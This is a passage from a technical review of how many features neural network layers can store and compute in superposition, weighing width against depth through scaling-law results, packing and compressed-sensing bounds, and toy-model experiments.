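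Fahim and Karim attribute the penalty to weak training signals in the early layers of deep networks, and some of their results point to a failure of training. At a width of 512, their 24-layer model had a higher loss than their 16-layer model. A 24-layer model can do whatever a 16-layer model can if eight of its layers add nothing to the residual stream, so the extra loss must come from how it was trained. They trained every model with the same peak learning rate and a single random seed, and they acknowledge that methods for stabilizing deep networks might reduce the penalty.

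Their general recommendations are less reliable than their data. To derive how fast width and depth should grow, they assume that excess depth carries no penalty. The loss then depends only on the parameter count, so no shape is better than another at a given size. They also advise against using more than about 2.5 ln(d) layers at width d, which is about 20 layers at a width of 2,432, but their best model with 3 billion parameters has that width and 40 layers. Its aspect ratio is 61, and their best model with 1 billion parameters has a ratio of 75. Both are close to the 64 that Liu and Gore obtained from the Chinchilla data. They have only two shapes near 7 billion parameters, which is too few to locate the optimum at that size.

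A result from particle physics also favours width. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) found that, for models with 10 million to 100 million parameters, the best aspect ratio grows roughly as the square root of the parameter count, as it does when a model gets wider at a fixed depth.

| | Models | Best depth grows as | Best width grows as | Best aspect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Gore | Language, Chinchilla data | N^(1/3) | N^(1/3) | Constant, about 64 |
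| Sun and colleagues | Language, 0.3 to 50 million parameters | N^0.46 | N^0.27 | Falls with size |
| Fahim and Karim | Language, up to 7 billion parameters | (compute)^0.12 | (compute)^0.34 | Rises with compute |
| *How to scale your HEP ML models* | Particle physics, 10 to 100 million parameters | Roughly constant | N^(1/2) | Rises with size |

Sun and colleagues and the particle-physics experiments overlap in size but still disagree, so small scale alone cannot explain the conflict. The training recipe better explains some of it. Sun and colleagues cite two earlier works on this point. Gemstones, a suite of models that McLeish and colleagues released in 2025, shows that recommended shapes depend on architecture and training choices. CompleteP is a training method that can make deep models more efficient. A recipe that suits shallow models would explain the penalty in *The Depth Delusion*,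 but not why Sun and colleagues preferred deep models, since they did not tune their recipe for depth either. Poor tuning is also unlikely to explain the preference for width in particle physics, where each model had its own learning rate and batch size.

The data may account for the rest. The models of Sun and colleagues read text one byte at a time and must assemble words from letters, which could take extra layers. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) gives some theoretical support for this kind of effect. It solves a simplified transformer that learns a regression task from examples in its input. For two of the three types of data studied, one layer was enough if the input contained plenty of examples. For the third, in which the correlations in the data changed from one input to the next, more depth always helped. The loss had separate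 terms for width and depth, as in Liu and Gore's formula, but the exponents and the rate at which depth should grow with width both depended on the data.

How the layers are connected could also change the best shape. In *Depth Memory*, González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026) added a memory that lets each layer retrieve what earlier layers computed. This improved predictions at 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and the gains held across standard aspect ratios. Liu and Gore expect such changes to mainly alter c_ℓ, which would shift the best ratio c_w/(2c_ℓ).

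### Equal loss for different reasons

For Katta's purposes, the exact position of the optimum is less important than whether two models like A and B can have the same loss. The results of Fahim and Karim contain five pairs in which one model is exactly twice as wide as the other and has a quarter as many layers. They do not discuss these pairs, but their list of losses allows the comparison:

| Parameters in the layers | Narrow model (layers × width) | Loss | Wide model (layers × width) | Loss | Difference |
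|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 million | 8 × 256 | 4.039 | 2 × 512 | 3.945 | −0.094 |
| 12.6 million | 16 × 256 | 3.929 | 4 × 512 | 3.793 | −0.136 |
| 25 million | 8 × 512 | 3.543 | 2 × 1,024 | 3.542 | −0.001 |
| 101 million | 32 × 512 | 3.441 | 8 × 1,024 | 3.406 | −0.035 |
| 944 million | 48 × 1,280 | 2.839 | 12 × 2,560 | 2.847 | +0.008 |

The wide model is clearly better in the two smallest pairs, perhaps because its larger embedding tables are a big part of such a small model. In the largest pair, the losses differ by about 0.3%, which is within the uncertainty Fahim and Karim estimate for single runs of this size. Real transformers can therefore satisfy Katta's first premise almost exactly.

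Liu and Gore's formula shows how this can happen even though shape matters. The following calculation applies their formula but is not one of their results. It places A and B a factor of √8 below and above the best ratio of 64, at about 23 and 181, and sets the size-related loss at the best shape to 1.

| | Best shape | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect ratio | 64 | 23 | 181 |
| Width term | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
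| Depth term | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Size-related loss | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.14 |

The totals differ by less than 3%, and a small shift in shape makes the two losses exactly equal. This happens when A's aspect ratio is about 21, a third of the best ratio, and B's is about 171. With 1.47 billion parameters, A would have about 65 layers of width 1,380 and B about 16 layers of width 2,760. Any curve that rises on both sides of a best shape passes through the same loss twice, so two shapes can have equal losses even if the curve is not flat.

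Other pairs are less closely matched. In the earlier example, where A has 48 layers of width 1,600 and B has 12 layers of width 3,200, the formula gives size-related losses of 0.30 nats for A and 0.37 for B. To match A's loss without changing its shape, B would need 83% more parameters, which would give its layers 50% more dimensions in total than before. If it held the same features as A, it would then have only 1.3 times as many per dimension as A, instead of twice as many. The formula seems to overestimate how much having few layers raises the loss, so the true figure is probably between 1.3 and 2.

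Even when A and B have the same total loss, the terms that make it up differ. A's width term is always twice B's, because A is half as wide. If Liu and Gore are right that this term comes from interference, then interference adds twice as much to A's loss as to B's, and A makes up for it with its additional layers. This fits poorly with Katta's table, where B is the more crowded model, and better with the case in which features persist through the layers and B has half as many per dimension as A. The two models might still have the same features, with A reading them less accurately and B doing less with them. But they might also have different features, and we couldn't tell from their equal losses.

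## How many features a layer of fixed width can represent

Katta's two models contradict each other only if their layers are close to full, so the argument depends on how many features a layer of width d can hold. Published answers range from a few features per dimension to a number that grows exponentially with d. They differ because they assume different readouts, inputs and tolerances for error.

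### The variance that a linear readout loses

Suppose a layer with d dimensions stores n uncorrelated features, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and a linear readout estimates all of them. At least n − d perpendicular combinations of features cancel out in the activation vector. The readout cannot recover any of their variance, so its total squared error is at least n − d. Shi and colleagues state this bound and give an arrangement of directions that attains it.

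The total variance is n, so a linear readout can explain at most d/n of it on average. The earlier example of two features in one dimension reaches this limit, with half of each feature's variance explained. In the example where each model has learned a million features, A has 13 features per dimension and B has 26, so a linear readout could explain at most about 8% of the variance in A and 4% in B. Making the features rarer would not raise these limits, because the bound does not depend on p.

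This seems to rule out dense superposition with a linear readout. But the share of variance is a strict test for rare features, as the size of the interference shows.

### How much the directions must overlap

Give each of the n feature directions a length of 1 and put all their inner products in an n × n table. The entries on the diagonal are 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to n, and at most d of them are non-zero. The squares of d numbers with a fixed total have the smallest sum when the numbers are equal. Here each would be n/d, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least n²/d. This is also the sum of all the squared entries in the table. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves at least n(n − d)/d for the n(n − 1) entries off the diagonal, so

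mean squared overlap ≥ (n − d)/[d(n − 1)].

This is a form of the Welch bound. The largest overlap must be at least the square root of the right-hand side. When n is much larger than d, the right-hand side is close to 1/d, which is also the mean squared overlap of random directions. Arranging the directions carefully can therefore lower the mean squared overlap only slightly, though it can avoid the unusually large overlaps that occur by chance. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a typical overlap is 1/√4096 = 1/64, or about 0.016.

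An overlap of this size is harmless on its own, but the overlaps add up when several features are active at once. Suppose 100 other features are active, each with the value 1. If their overlaps with the feature being read have random signs, they partly cancel. Their variances add up to 100/4,096, so the interference has a standard deviation of 10/64, or about 0.16. If all 100 overlaps have the same sign, they add up to 100/64, or about 1.6, which is more than the value of 1 that the readout is meant to detect.

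With random directions, some inputs cause even more interference. Among a million such directions, the 100 with the largest positive overlap with a given feature have an average overlap of about 0.06, so an input that activated exactly those 100 features would cause interference of about 6. Such an input almost never occurs if the 100 active features are chosen at random from the million.

With typical interference of 0.16, a readout can also be useful even when it explains almost none of the variance. If 100 of a million features are active, each feature is active on one input in 10,000, so its standard deviation is only 0.01 and nearly all the variance in its reading is noise. But when the feature is active, its value is 1, which is more than six times the standard deviation of the noise. If the next layer treats a feature as present whenever its reading exceeds 0.7, and the interference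 is roughly Gaussian, it will miss about 3 of the 100 active features and wrongly report about 4 of the 999,900 inactive ones.

### A guarantee for every input

These error rates assume that the active features are unrelated, which is often false in real text. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can have similar directions. Their overlap helps on typical inputs, where each is evidence for the other, but could cause errors on text about Christmas in July. A guarantee that also covers unusual combinations would be useful for a model that must handle them.

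Garg and colleagues bounded the width needed for one linear map to read each of n features to within an error of ε on every input with at most k active features. A width of order k²·log n is enough, and a width of at least order (k²/log k)·log(n/k) is necessary, with constants that depend on ε. Up to logarithmic factors, the width must therefore grow with the square of the number of active features.

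The proof that a width d of order k²·log n is enough uses random directions, with every entry set to either 1/√d or −1/√d. The overlap between two such directions is an average of d random signs, and its size exceeds a limit μ with probability at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are about n²/2 pairs, so a width of order (log n)/μ² makes it likely that no pair exceeds the limit. The interference from k active features is then at most kμ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps the interference at most ε and, for a fixed ε, gives the stated width.

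The proof that no layer can do much better starts with a narrower layer and constructs an input on which it fails. The table of inner products between probes and directions has rank at most d, and its diagonal entries are close to 1. By a theorem of Noga Alon, such a table cannot have low rank if all its other entries are small. The theorem implies that every group of about n/(4k) features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a classical result about graphs, then implies that there are many such pairs, so some probe must pick up more than ε/k from each of at least 2k other features. At least k of these features push the reading in the same direction, so an input on which exactly k of them are active causes an error larger than ε.

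Adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe does not significantly reduce the required width. If the ReLU's output is positive exactly when the feature is active, then the linear reading before the ReLU must be higher on every input with the feature than on any input without it, so a threshold on that reading would work equally well. The ReLU helped in the example of two features in one dimension because success there was measured by variance explained. A threshold on the linear reading was already enough to distinguish the two features when only one was active.

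The proof has to use the probes because features with overlapping directions do not always interfere, as the example of "cat" and "happy" showed. Garg and colleagues construct a layer in which every feature direction consists of a large part shared by all features and a small individual part. The directions are almost parallel, yet every feature remains readable because the probes are nearly perpendicular to the shared part. This construction is impossible if all directions and probes have a length close to 1. Without that restriction, a trained layer with strongly overlapping directions is not necessarily full.

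### Compressed sensing and the origin of the packing bound

If the readout can be any algorithm, the layer needs much less width. But when n exceeds d, some different inputs produce the same activation vector, so no algorithm can recover every input unless the inputs are restricted. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours, representing red, green and blue by three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Equal amounts of all three cancel, so a dark red (1/3 red) and a salmon colour (1 red, 2/3 green, 2/3 blue) are represented by the same point. If at most two of the three components may be non-zero, each point corresponds to only one colour.

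Compressed sensing extends this idea to many dimensions. If the n features have suitable directions, such as random ones, a width of order k·log(n/k) is enough to exactly recover every input with at most k active features. One method is to choose, from all the sets of feature values that could have produced the activation vector, the set whose absolute values have the smallest sum. The expression k·log(n/k) is roughly the logarithm of the number of ways to choose k features out of n, so the width grows in proportion to the information needed to identify the active features.

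Katta's packing bound is this formula with k replaced by np, the average number of active features, which gives d ≥ C·n·p·log(1/p). Elhage and colleagues noted that compressed-sensing algorithms are more powerful than their toy model, which reads the features back with only one linear map and one ReLU. A layer too narrow for the algorithms is therefore also too narrow for the toy model, so a result about compressed sensing gives an upper limit on superposition.

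A transformer has many layers in which to decode its features, so it may not need to decode them in one step. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can run such iterative decoding algorithms, but adds that it is unknown how much of the available capacity language models use.

### Allowing rare errors

Much of the gap between k² and k disappears, even with a simple linear readout, if the readout may occasionally fail. Vompa shows that for any set of k features chosen in advance, random directions and such a readout keep all n errors below ε with high probability at a width of order k·log n. The k² width comes from requiring the same directions to work for every possible set.

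The difference is large in practice. The following table shows the results of the published formulas for a layer with a million features and a permitted error of 1/2. The last column uses C = 1 for illustration, since its value is unknown.

| Active features k | Sufficient width, every input (Garg and colleagues) | Sufficient width, one chosen set, 99% success (Vompa) | k·log(n/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
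| 5 | 5,500 | 760 | 61 |
| 20 | 88,000 | 3,100 | 220 |
| 100 | 2.2 million | 15,300 | 920 |

With 100 active features, the construction that covers every input needs more dimensions than features, so giving each feature its own dimension would take fewer. But the formula only gives a sufficient width, so superposition may still be possible under this guarantee. The lower bound of Garg and colleagues has an unspecified constant, and their version for features with a range of values applies only when n exceeds 5k³/ε², which is 20 million here.

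Ivanitskiy and colleagues found the same kind of gap for features that are either on or off. Their readout uses the storage directions as probes, then applies a bias and a ReLU. It succeeds if its output is positive for exactly the active features. With well-spread directions, it succeeds on every input with up to about √d active features. If the active features are chosen at random, it usually succeeds with up to order d/log n of them.

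The worst case can be calculated exactly for an equiangular tight frame, an arrangement in which all pairs of directions overlap by the same amount and the Welch bound holds with equality. Such frames exist only for some combinations of feature count n and width d. With a width of 4,096 and about a million features, each overlap would be just under 1/64, and the readout would work for any 32 active features. The readout would be at most 0.50 for an inactive feature and at least 0.52 for an active one, so a threshold could separate them. With 33 active features, the two ranges would overlap and the readout would fail on some inputs.

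The growth rates exaggerate the advantage of random inputs at this width. For the same arrangement, the average-case theorem of Ivanitskiy and colleagues guarantees a 99% chance of a perfect result only up to about 16 active features. This is fewer than the 32 that always work, because the theorem's constants are conservative. Accepting a few mistakes brings a larger gain. In the calculation with 100 active features, about seven of a million readings were wrong. Whether a language model can tolerate such mistakes depends on how much they raise its loss, which none of these theorems measures.

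### Exponentially many, or a fixed number per dimension

The formula k·log(n/k) implies exponential or linear growth in the number of features a layer can hold, depending on what stays constant as features are added. If k, the number of features active on each input, is fixed, the largest possible n is k·e^(d/(Ck)), which grows exponentially with the width d. Features must then become rarer on average as more are added. If p, the fraction of features active on each input, is fixed instead, k grows with n, and the largest possible n is d/[C·p·log(1/p)], which is proportional to the width. Elhage and colleagues make this point about their own bound, which looks exponential if one ignores the growth of k with n.

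In an intermediate case, features differ in frequency and p falls in proportion to 1/rank, as word frequencies roughly do. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n grows like log n, so the number of active features does too. The required width d is then of order (log n)², so n can grow like e raised to a multiple of √d.

To compare the three cases, suppose we double the width of a layer that represents a million features, the most it can, with 100 active on average. The unknown constant C does not affect the results.

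| What happens to p as features are added | Active features after doubling | Total features after doubling |
|---|---|---|
| p is fixed | 200 | 2 million |
| p falls as 1/rank | about 136 | about 100 million |
| p falls as 1/n, so k is fixed | 100 | 10 billion |

The middle row treats k·log(n/k) as a rule for features of unequal frequency, which is an approximation.

For Katta's two models, fixed p is the right assumption. A layer of B holds four times as many features as a layer of A, so if common and rare features are spread evenly over the layers, it also has four times as many active ones, however much frequencies vary between features. The ratio n/k stays the same, so B's layers need four times the width of A's, but they are only twice as wide. If every input had to be readable by one linear map, the k² in the bounds of Garg and colleagues would raise the required width to about sixteen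 times A's. The other rows of the table matter for a larger model that adds new features, since most of those would presumably be rare.

### Counting yes/no properties

A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 sets a different kind of limit. Take N inputs and label each of them yes or no, which can be done in 2^N ways. A linear readout can detect a labelling if a flat boundary through the origin separates the activation vectors of the "yes" inputs from those of the "no" inputs. If the vectors are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent, the number of labellings it can detect is

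2[C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a.

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) retraces Cover's proof, which adds one input at a time. If a boundary that separates the old inputs can also pass through the new one, tilting it slightly in either direction gives the new input either label, so the old labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. The number of labellings that extend in two ways equals the number of separable labellings of N inputs in d − 1 dimensions. Repeating this step produces the formula.

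A linear readout can detect every labelling of up to d inputs and exactly half of the labellings of 2d inputs. Beyond 2d, the share falls quickly towards zero. At a width of 4,096, it is one half for 8,192 inputs and less than one in 10⁷⁰ for 10,000. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that the readout can detect even fewer labellings if the vectors are not in general position. This could well be the case for real activations.

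Cover's theorem proves that no layer can make every property of its inputs linearly readable, since a linear readout can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible labellings of a large set of texts. But it hardly limits the number of useful features. For a billion inputs and a width of 4,096, the formula still allows roughly 2^79,000 labellings, far more than the number of features anyone attributes to a language model. Almost all labellings are also arbitrary, like the results of a billion coin tosses, so representing them would not help a model. The theorem also ignores noise, counting a labelling as readable however close the inputs are to the boundary.

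### Finite precision

The last limit applies to any code and any readout. In principle, a single real number with unlimited digits could record every feature, so width limits what a layer can store only if its activations have limited precision. Shi and colleagues calculate that if each of the layer's d coordinates lies between −R and R, and values must differ by at least δ to be distinguishable, the layer has at most (1 + 2R/δ)^d distinguishable states.

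With 16 bits per coordinate, a layer of width 4,096 can store at most 65,536 bits. Recording which 100 of a million features are active takes about 1,470 bits, so even one bit per coordinate would be enough in principle. A practical code needs some of the spare capacity to protect against noise and make the features easy to read.

The same count limits Katta's proposed solution, a code whose capacity grows with the square of the width. An independent feature that is active with probability p takes H(p) = −p·log₂p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) bits to record on average. A layer of width d with b usable bits per coordinate can therefore store at most b·d/H(p) such features. With p and b fixed, this limit is proportional to d, so a quadratic code must fail once the layer is wide enough. Spreading features over groups of a fixed number of layers does not help, since a group's bits also grow only in proportion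 to d. A quadratic code could avoid the limit if precision rose with width or if the features were so strongly correlated that each additional one carried little new information.

A layer of ordinary width may be far from the limit. For p = 0.01, H(p) is about 0.081 bits, so 16 usable bits per coordinate would allow about 198 features per dimension, and 2 bits would allow about 25. The packing bound with C = 1 allowed 21.7. Model B has 26 features per dimension, which is well within the 16-bit limit but over both the 2-bit limit and the packing bound.

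### Whether real layers are full

To work out how much of a layer's capacity is in use, we would need to know n, k, the permitted error and the readout the next layer uses. No one has measured all of these for a trained language model, and counting the features is an unsolved problem. Compressed sensing assumes that the directions are known, but in a trained network they have to be estimated along with the features. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) explains that even when the directions are given, the search for the active features can have many local optima.

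*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) measures superposition without counting features directly. It trains a sparse autoencoder and calculates the entropy H of how activity is distributed over the dictionary entries. The exponential of H is the number of "effective features", and dividing it by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. Five equally active features in two neurons would score 2.5. But rare features add little to the effective count, so a network with 1,000 interpretable features might have only 50 effective ones. The measure also depends on what the autoencoder finds. Researchers can use it to compare how layers distribute their activity, but not to tell whether a layer has room for more features.

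Small trained models better show what it could mean for a layer to be full. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues on 10,000 equally common and important features, of which 50 were active on average. Narrow models represented some features well and others almost not at all. Wider models represented more features, until at a critical width they represented all of them. Additional width beyond that point reduced interference. The critical width grew roughly as k·log(n/k), where n is the number of features and k is the average number active, as the required width does in compressed sensing.

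These results do not support Katta's equation, in which the number of features per dimension depends only on p. Guo and colleagues kept p fixed while they varied the width, and the number of represented features per dimension peaked near the critical width. Above the critical width, the layers could have represented more features. Below it, the models left features out, so they were full in the sense that representing another would not have reduced the loss, but the number they represented per dimension still changed with the width.

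When feature frequencies followed a power law, the critical width was larger and the models represented the most common features first. Language has a great many rare features, so a language model could well be below its critical width, which would somewhat favour Katta's premise. But nobody knows a language model's critical width, and the toy model has only one layer of storage and independent features. Storage may not be the first limit a model reaches, since computing features can take exponentially more neurons than representing them. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove this for a broad class of problems in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*.

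## How parameters limit the features a network can compute

If a layer stores the features "this text is in French" and "this text is a contract", some later part of the network still has to compute "this text is a French contract" from them. If features are either 0 or 1, one neuron can do this by adding the readings of the two features and checking whether the sum exceeds 1.5.

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wide the stored vector must be for this to work for every pair of features at once, with random directions and randomly chosen active features. For a million features with 100 active, its leading-order formula gives about 27,500 dimensions. Raising the threshold from 1.5 to its best value lowers this to about 20,600. A higher threshold is better because about 100 million pairs have one active feature and only 4,950 have two, so false alarms have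 many more chances to occur than misses.

A vector of that width supports about 500 billion ANDs, roughly 1,200 times the square of its width. But each AND has its own neuron, and no network has 500 billion neurons in a layer. A real layer would have to compute many features with few neurons and write the results back into shared dimensions. This is called computation in superposition.

### The bits needed to choose what to compute

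Adler and Shavit asked how many neurons such a computation requires. In their main task, the network receives n features, very few of which are active, and a list specifies n' pairs of them. The network must output the AND of each pair in list order. The inputs and outputs are both in superposition. The architecture is fixed, so only the parameters can depend on the list.

The lower bound comes from counting the possible lists. Two different lists require different outputs on some input, so they need different parameters. Parameters totaling B bits can take at most 2^B values, so B must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible lists. This logarithm is of order n'·log n'. For example, 10,000 features form about 50 million pairs. An ordered list of a million of these pairs takes about 25.6 bits per pair, or 25.6 million bits in total.

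A network with a fixed number of d × d matrices and a fixed number of bits per parameter holds a number of bits proportional to d², so its width d must be at least of order √(n'·log n'). A layer of width d can compute at most order d²/log d features from such a list. If each parameter held 2 bits, the list in the example would need 12.8 million parameters, about as many as one transformer layer of width 1,030. Storing the million results, with a fixed number active at once, requires only a width of order log n'.

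The argument does not depend on the outputs being ANDs. Adler and Shavit prove a bound of the same form for permutations, where the network only rearranges the features and computes nothing new. In both cases, the network needs enough parameters to specify which of many possible tasks it performs.

The bound also holds if the network is allowed to be permanently wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, with ε below 1/2. Adler and Shavit select a set of lists of which any two disagree on more than a fraction 2ε of inputs, like the codewords of an error-correcting code. No single setting of the parameters can meet this error limit for two of them, and the set is still large enough to require order n'·log n' bits. Shi and colleagues point out that this error rate applies only to inputs that activate exactly one listed pair. If every pair counted, a network that always answered "no" would be right 98%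 of the time in the example.

The bound may overstate how many parameters a real model needs, for two reasons. First, it applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list in the family, so a particular list with a simple pattern may need far fewer parameters. Second, many of the bits specify the order of the outputs. Without a required order, the list in the example takes about 7.1 million bits instead of 25.6 million. Training can determine where a network's outputs go, and later layers can adapt, so the unordered count may be more appropriate. For unordered lists with errors, Adler and Shavit prove only that order n' bits are necessary, which limits a layer to order d² features instead of d²/log d.

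### A construction close to the limit

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that computes any such list with order √n'·log n' neurons. It represents each feature by a code, which is a small random set of neurons, and reads the feature by averaging over them. Each AND in the list gets a new code, and the network sends both inputs of the AND to the neurons in that code. Each of these neurons then receives the number of active inputs, which is 0, 1 or 2. After a bias of −1 and a ReLU, it outputs 1 if both inputs are active and 0 otherwise.

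Codes overlap, so some neurons also respond to the wrong pairs. Another round of averaging and thresholding removes this noise, so the next layer can start from exact values. An input that appears in many pairs would activate too many codes, so the construction instead gives each input in more than n'^(1/4) pairs one reusable code.

This construction comes within a factor of about √(log n') of the lower bound, but only for inputs with at most two active features. Allowing k active features multiplies the width by a factor of order k·2^k·log n. For k = 10, k·2^k is already 10,240, so we can infer little from the construction about a layer with 100 active features. The lower bound still applies to such a layer, because a network that can handle 100 active features must also handle two.

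### Computing every pair at once

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that computes the ANDs of all pairs of n features. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it outputs zero unless at least two of its inputs are active. To read the AND of two features, one averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both. Each of these neurons outputs at least 1 if both features are active, but if only one is active, a neuron outputs more than zero only if it is also connected to another active feature.

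Such coincidences are rare when few features are active. Hänni and colleagues connect each input to each neuron with a probability of about log²n/√d. About log⁴n neurons are then connected to both features in a given pair, and a fraction of about log²n/√d of those are also connected to any particular third feature. The error therefore falls roughly as 1/√d. For a fixed error and number of active features, a width of order log⁸n is enough if every input has its own dimension. If the inputs are in superposition, a width of order √n is enough, up to logarithmic factors.

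A million inputs form about 500 billion pairs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the construction by Hänni and colleagues computes the AND of every pair with a width of about 1,000, whereas Adler and Shavit's lower bound seems to require at least 700,000. The two results are consistent because computing all the ANDs is one fixed task, which a short rule can specify. The construction's random connections contain no information about which ANDs a later layer will use. If that layer uses a million particular ANDs, the weights that read them need enough bits to specify which ones.

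Shi and colleagues show that the readouts do not explain the difference, even though Hänni and colleagues allow small errors and Adler and Shavit do not, because thresholding makes any reading of a yes/no feature exact if its error is below 1/2. Shi and colleagues also note that the result is far from practical sizes. For a million features, log⁸n is about 25 billion with logarithms to base 2.

Hänni and colleagues prove that even a layer with random weights makes all pairwise ANDs linearly readable if it is wide enough and few features are active. The readout adds the outputs of neurons where the two features' weights have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the others. A successful probe for "French contract" would therefore not show that a model has learned this feature or that later layers use it. If every readable feature counted as computed, an untrained layer could be credited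 with computing a very large number of features.

Errors can grow when many such layers are stacked. Hänni and colleagues add layers that reduce these errors, and they state that a network of width d can then imitate a circuit with about d^1.5 features in each layer, as long as the circuit's depth is polynomial in the number of features. They also informally estimate that a layer can both store and compute with about d² features, and they recommend dictionaries of that size for sparse autoencoders.

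### Whether training finds such computations

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) seemed to show a network that learned to compute in superposition. The network had 50 neurons and was trained to compute the ReLU of each of 100 rarely active inputs. It did better than a network that computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that different ReLUs were using the same neurons. In a second version with 25 neurons in each of two layers, the computation for a single input used neurons from both, which resembles Katta's idea of superposition across layers.

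Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different explanation for the one-layer network. Its inputs passed through a random embedding with slightly overlapping directions, and a residual connection carried them on to the output. As a result, a little of each input leaked into the other outputs. Bhagat and colleagues show that this is equivalent to training a plain network on the target

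y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M describes the leakage. The network could therefore lower its loss by correcting the leakage instead of computing more ReLUs.

To test this, they set M to zero, and the advantage disappeared. When they trained a network with leakage and then continued training it without leakage, it lost its advantage immediately. Making M larger improved the loss up to a point, and the neurons mostly read and wrote along the 50 directions in which M was strongest. Bhagat and colleagues did not fully work out what the network does, and Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs. Still, the experiment with M = 0 leaves little reason to see the original result as computation in superposition. They did not test the two-layer version, but it has the same kind of embedding and residual connection.

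Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then made training produce it by removing the leakage and replacing the squared error with the fourth power of the error. (Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.) One error of 0.5 adds as much to the loss as 25 errors of 0.1 under the squared error, and as much as 625 under the fourth power. Ignoring a feature causes large errors and sharing neurons causes many small ones, so the fourth power favours sharing.

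With the squared error, the network again computed half of the ReLUs and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 1/28 of the loss from ignoring half of them. Each feature activated a code of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belonged to the codes of 10 to 12 features. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations of one feature to the neurons of another feature's code, the strongest output always switched to the second feature. A description using only the codes and three other numbers reproduced the network's loss to within about 13%. The network's outputs were consistently too small, which limited the leakage into inactive features.

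Networks trained to compute ANDs give mixed support to the constructions. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) found codes like those in Adler and Shavit's construction in the weights of several small trained networks, with the inputs of each AND routed to shared neurons. For the task of computing the AND of every pair of inputs, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* reports that the learned network differs in key ways from the sparsely connected network of Hänni and colleagues. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, describes the learned circuits as dense.

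Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, but whether it does depends on the task and the loss. Language models minimize neither the squared error nor the fourth power of the error. Computing 100 functions with 50 neurons is far from the theoretical limit, and testing a single width cannot show whether capacity grows with d².

### The capacity of the two transformers

Katta's models A and B have the same number of parameters, but B is twice as wide and has a quarter as many layers. If each layer of width d can compute on the order of d²/log d features, all ℓ layers together can compute on the order of ℓd²/log d. This is proportional to N/log d, where N is the number of parameters, so the number of computable features depends almost entirely on N, as Katta thought it should. This is an inference from the bounds for lists of ANDs, and nobody has proved such a limit for the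 features of a language model.

The table below compares B's total capacity with A's under different rules, when A has a width of 1,600. It omits constant factors because they cancel in the ratio.

| Features per layer grow as | Basis | Total capacity of B relative to A |
|---|---|---|
| d | Packing bound, fixed activation probability | 0.50 |
| d^1.5 | Deep circuits of Hänni and colleagues | 0.71 |
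| d²/(log d)² | Construction of Adler and Shavit | 0.84 |
| d²/log d | Upper limit of Adler and Shavit, ordered lists | 0.91 |
| d² | Upper limit for unordered lists with errors | 1.00 |

With ordinary superposition, the number of features a layer can compute is limited to order d², because the layer has order d² parameters to specify what it computes. Katta thought a d² capacity would need a new code. Dividing the number of features by the number of layers also makes more sense for computation than it did for storage, because a feature may occupy many layers but only one of them has to compute it.

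But a layer must also store the features it computes, so the packing bound still limits it to d/[C·p·log(1/p)] features, where p is the probability that a feature is active. If C and the unknown constant in d²/log d are both 1, the two limits are equal at p = 1/d, or one input in 1,600 for model A. For more common features, storage is the tighter limit, and model B still has only half of A's capacity if each feature occupies one layer. For rarer features, computation is the tighter limit, and the difference between the models nearly disappears. Many features of language are probably that rare, but the real constants could move the boundary far in either direction.

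Even if A and B had equal capacity, they might not be able to compute the same features. Some features depend on others that the network must compute first, and B has fewer layers for this. Hänni and colleagues' method can compress several steps of a circuit into one layer, but the width it needs grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### Bits per parameter

Adler and Shavit assume that each parameter holds a fixed number of bits. The theory of associative memory shows how a weight matrix can store information in proportion to its size. For each question and its answer, one multiplies the answer's vector by the transpose of the question's vector to get a d × d matrix. The weight matrix is the sum of these matrices. Multiplying it by a question's vector gives the vector of the right answer plus noise from the other pairs.

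With random vectors of length 1, every other stored pair adds noise of about 1/√d × 1/√d = 1/d to the score of a given answer. For m pairs, the noise adds up to about √m/d, while the right answer scores about 1. The memory therefore works until m approaches d²/log d, the same growth as in the bound for permutations. At a width of 4,096, 250,000 pairs produce noise of about 0.12, and the right answer has the highest score for about 99.9% of questions. The memory then stores 61 pairs per dimension, but only about a quarter of a bit per parameter.

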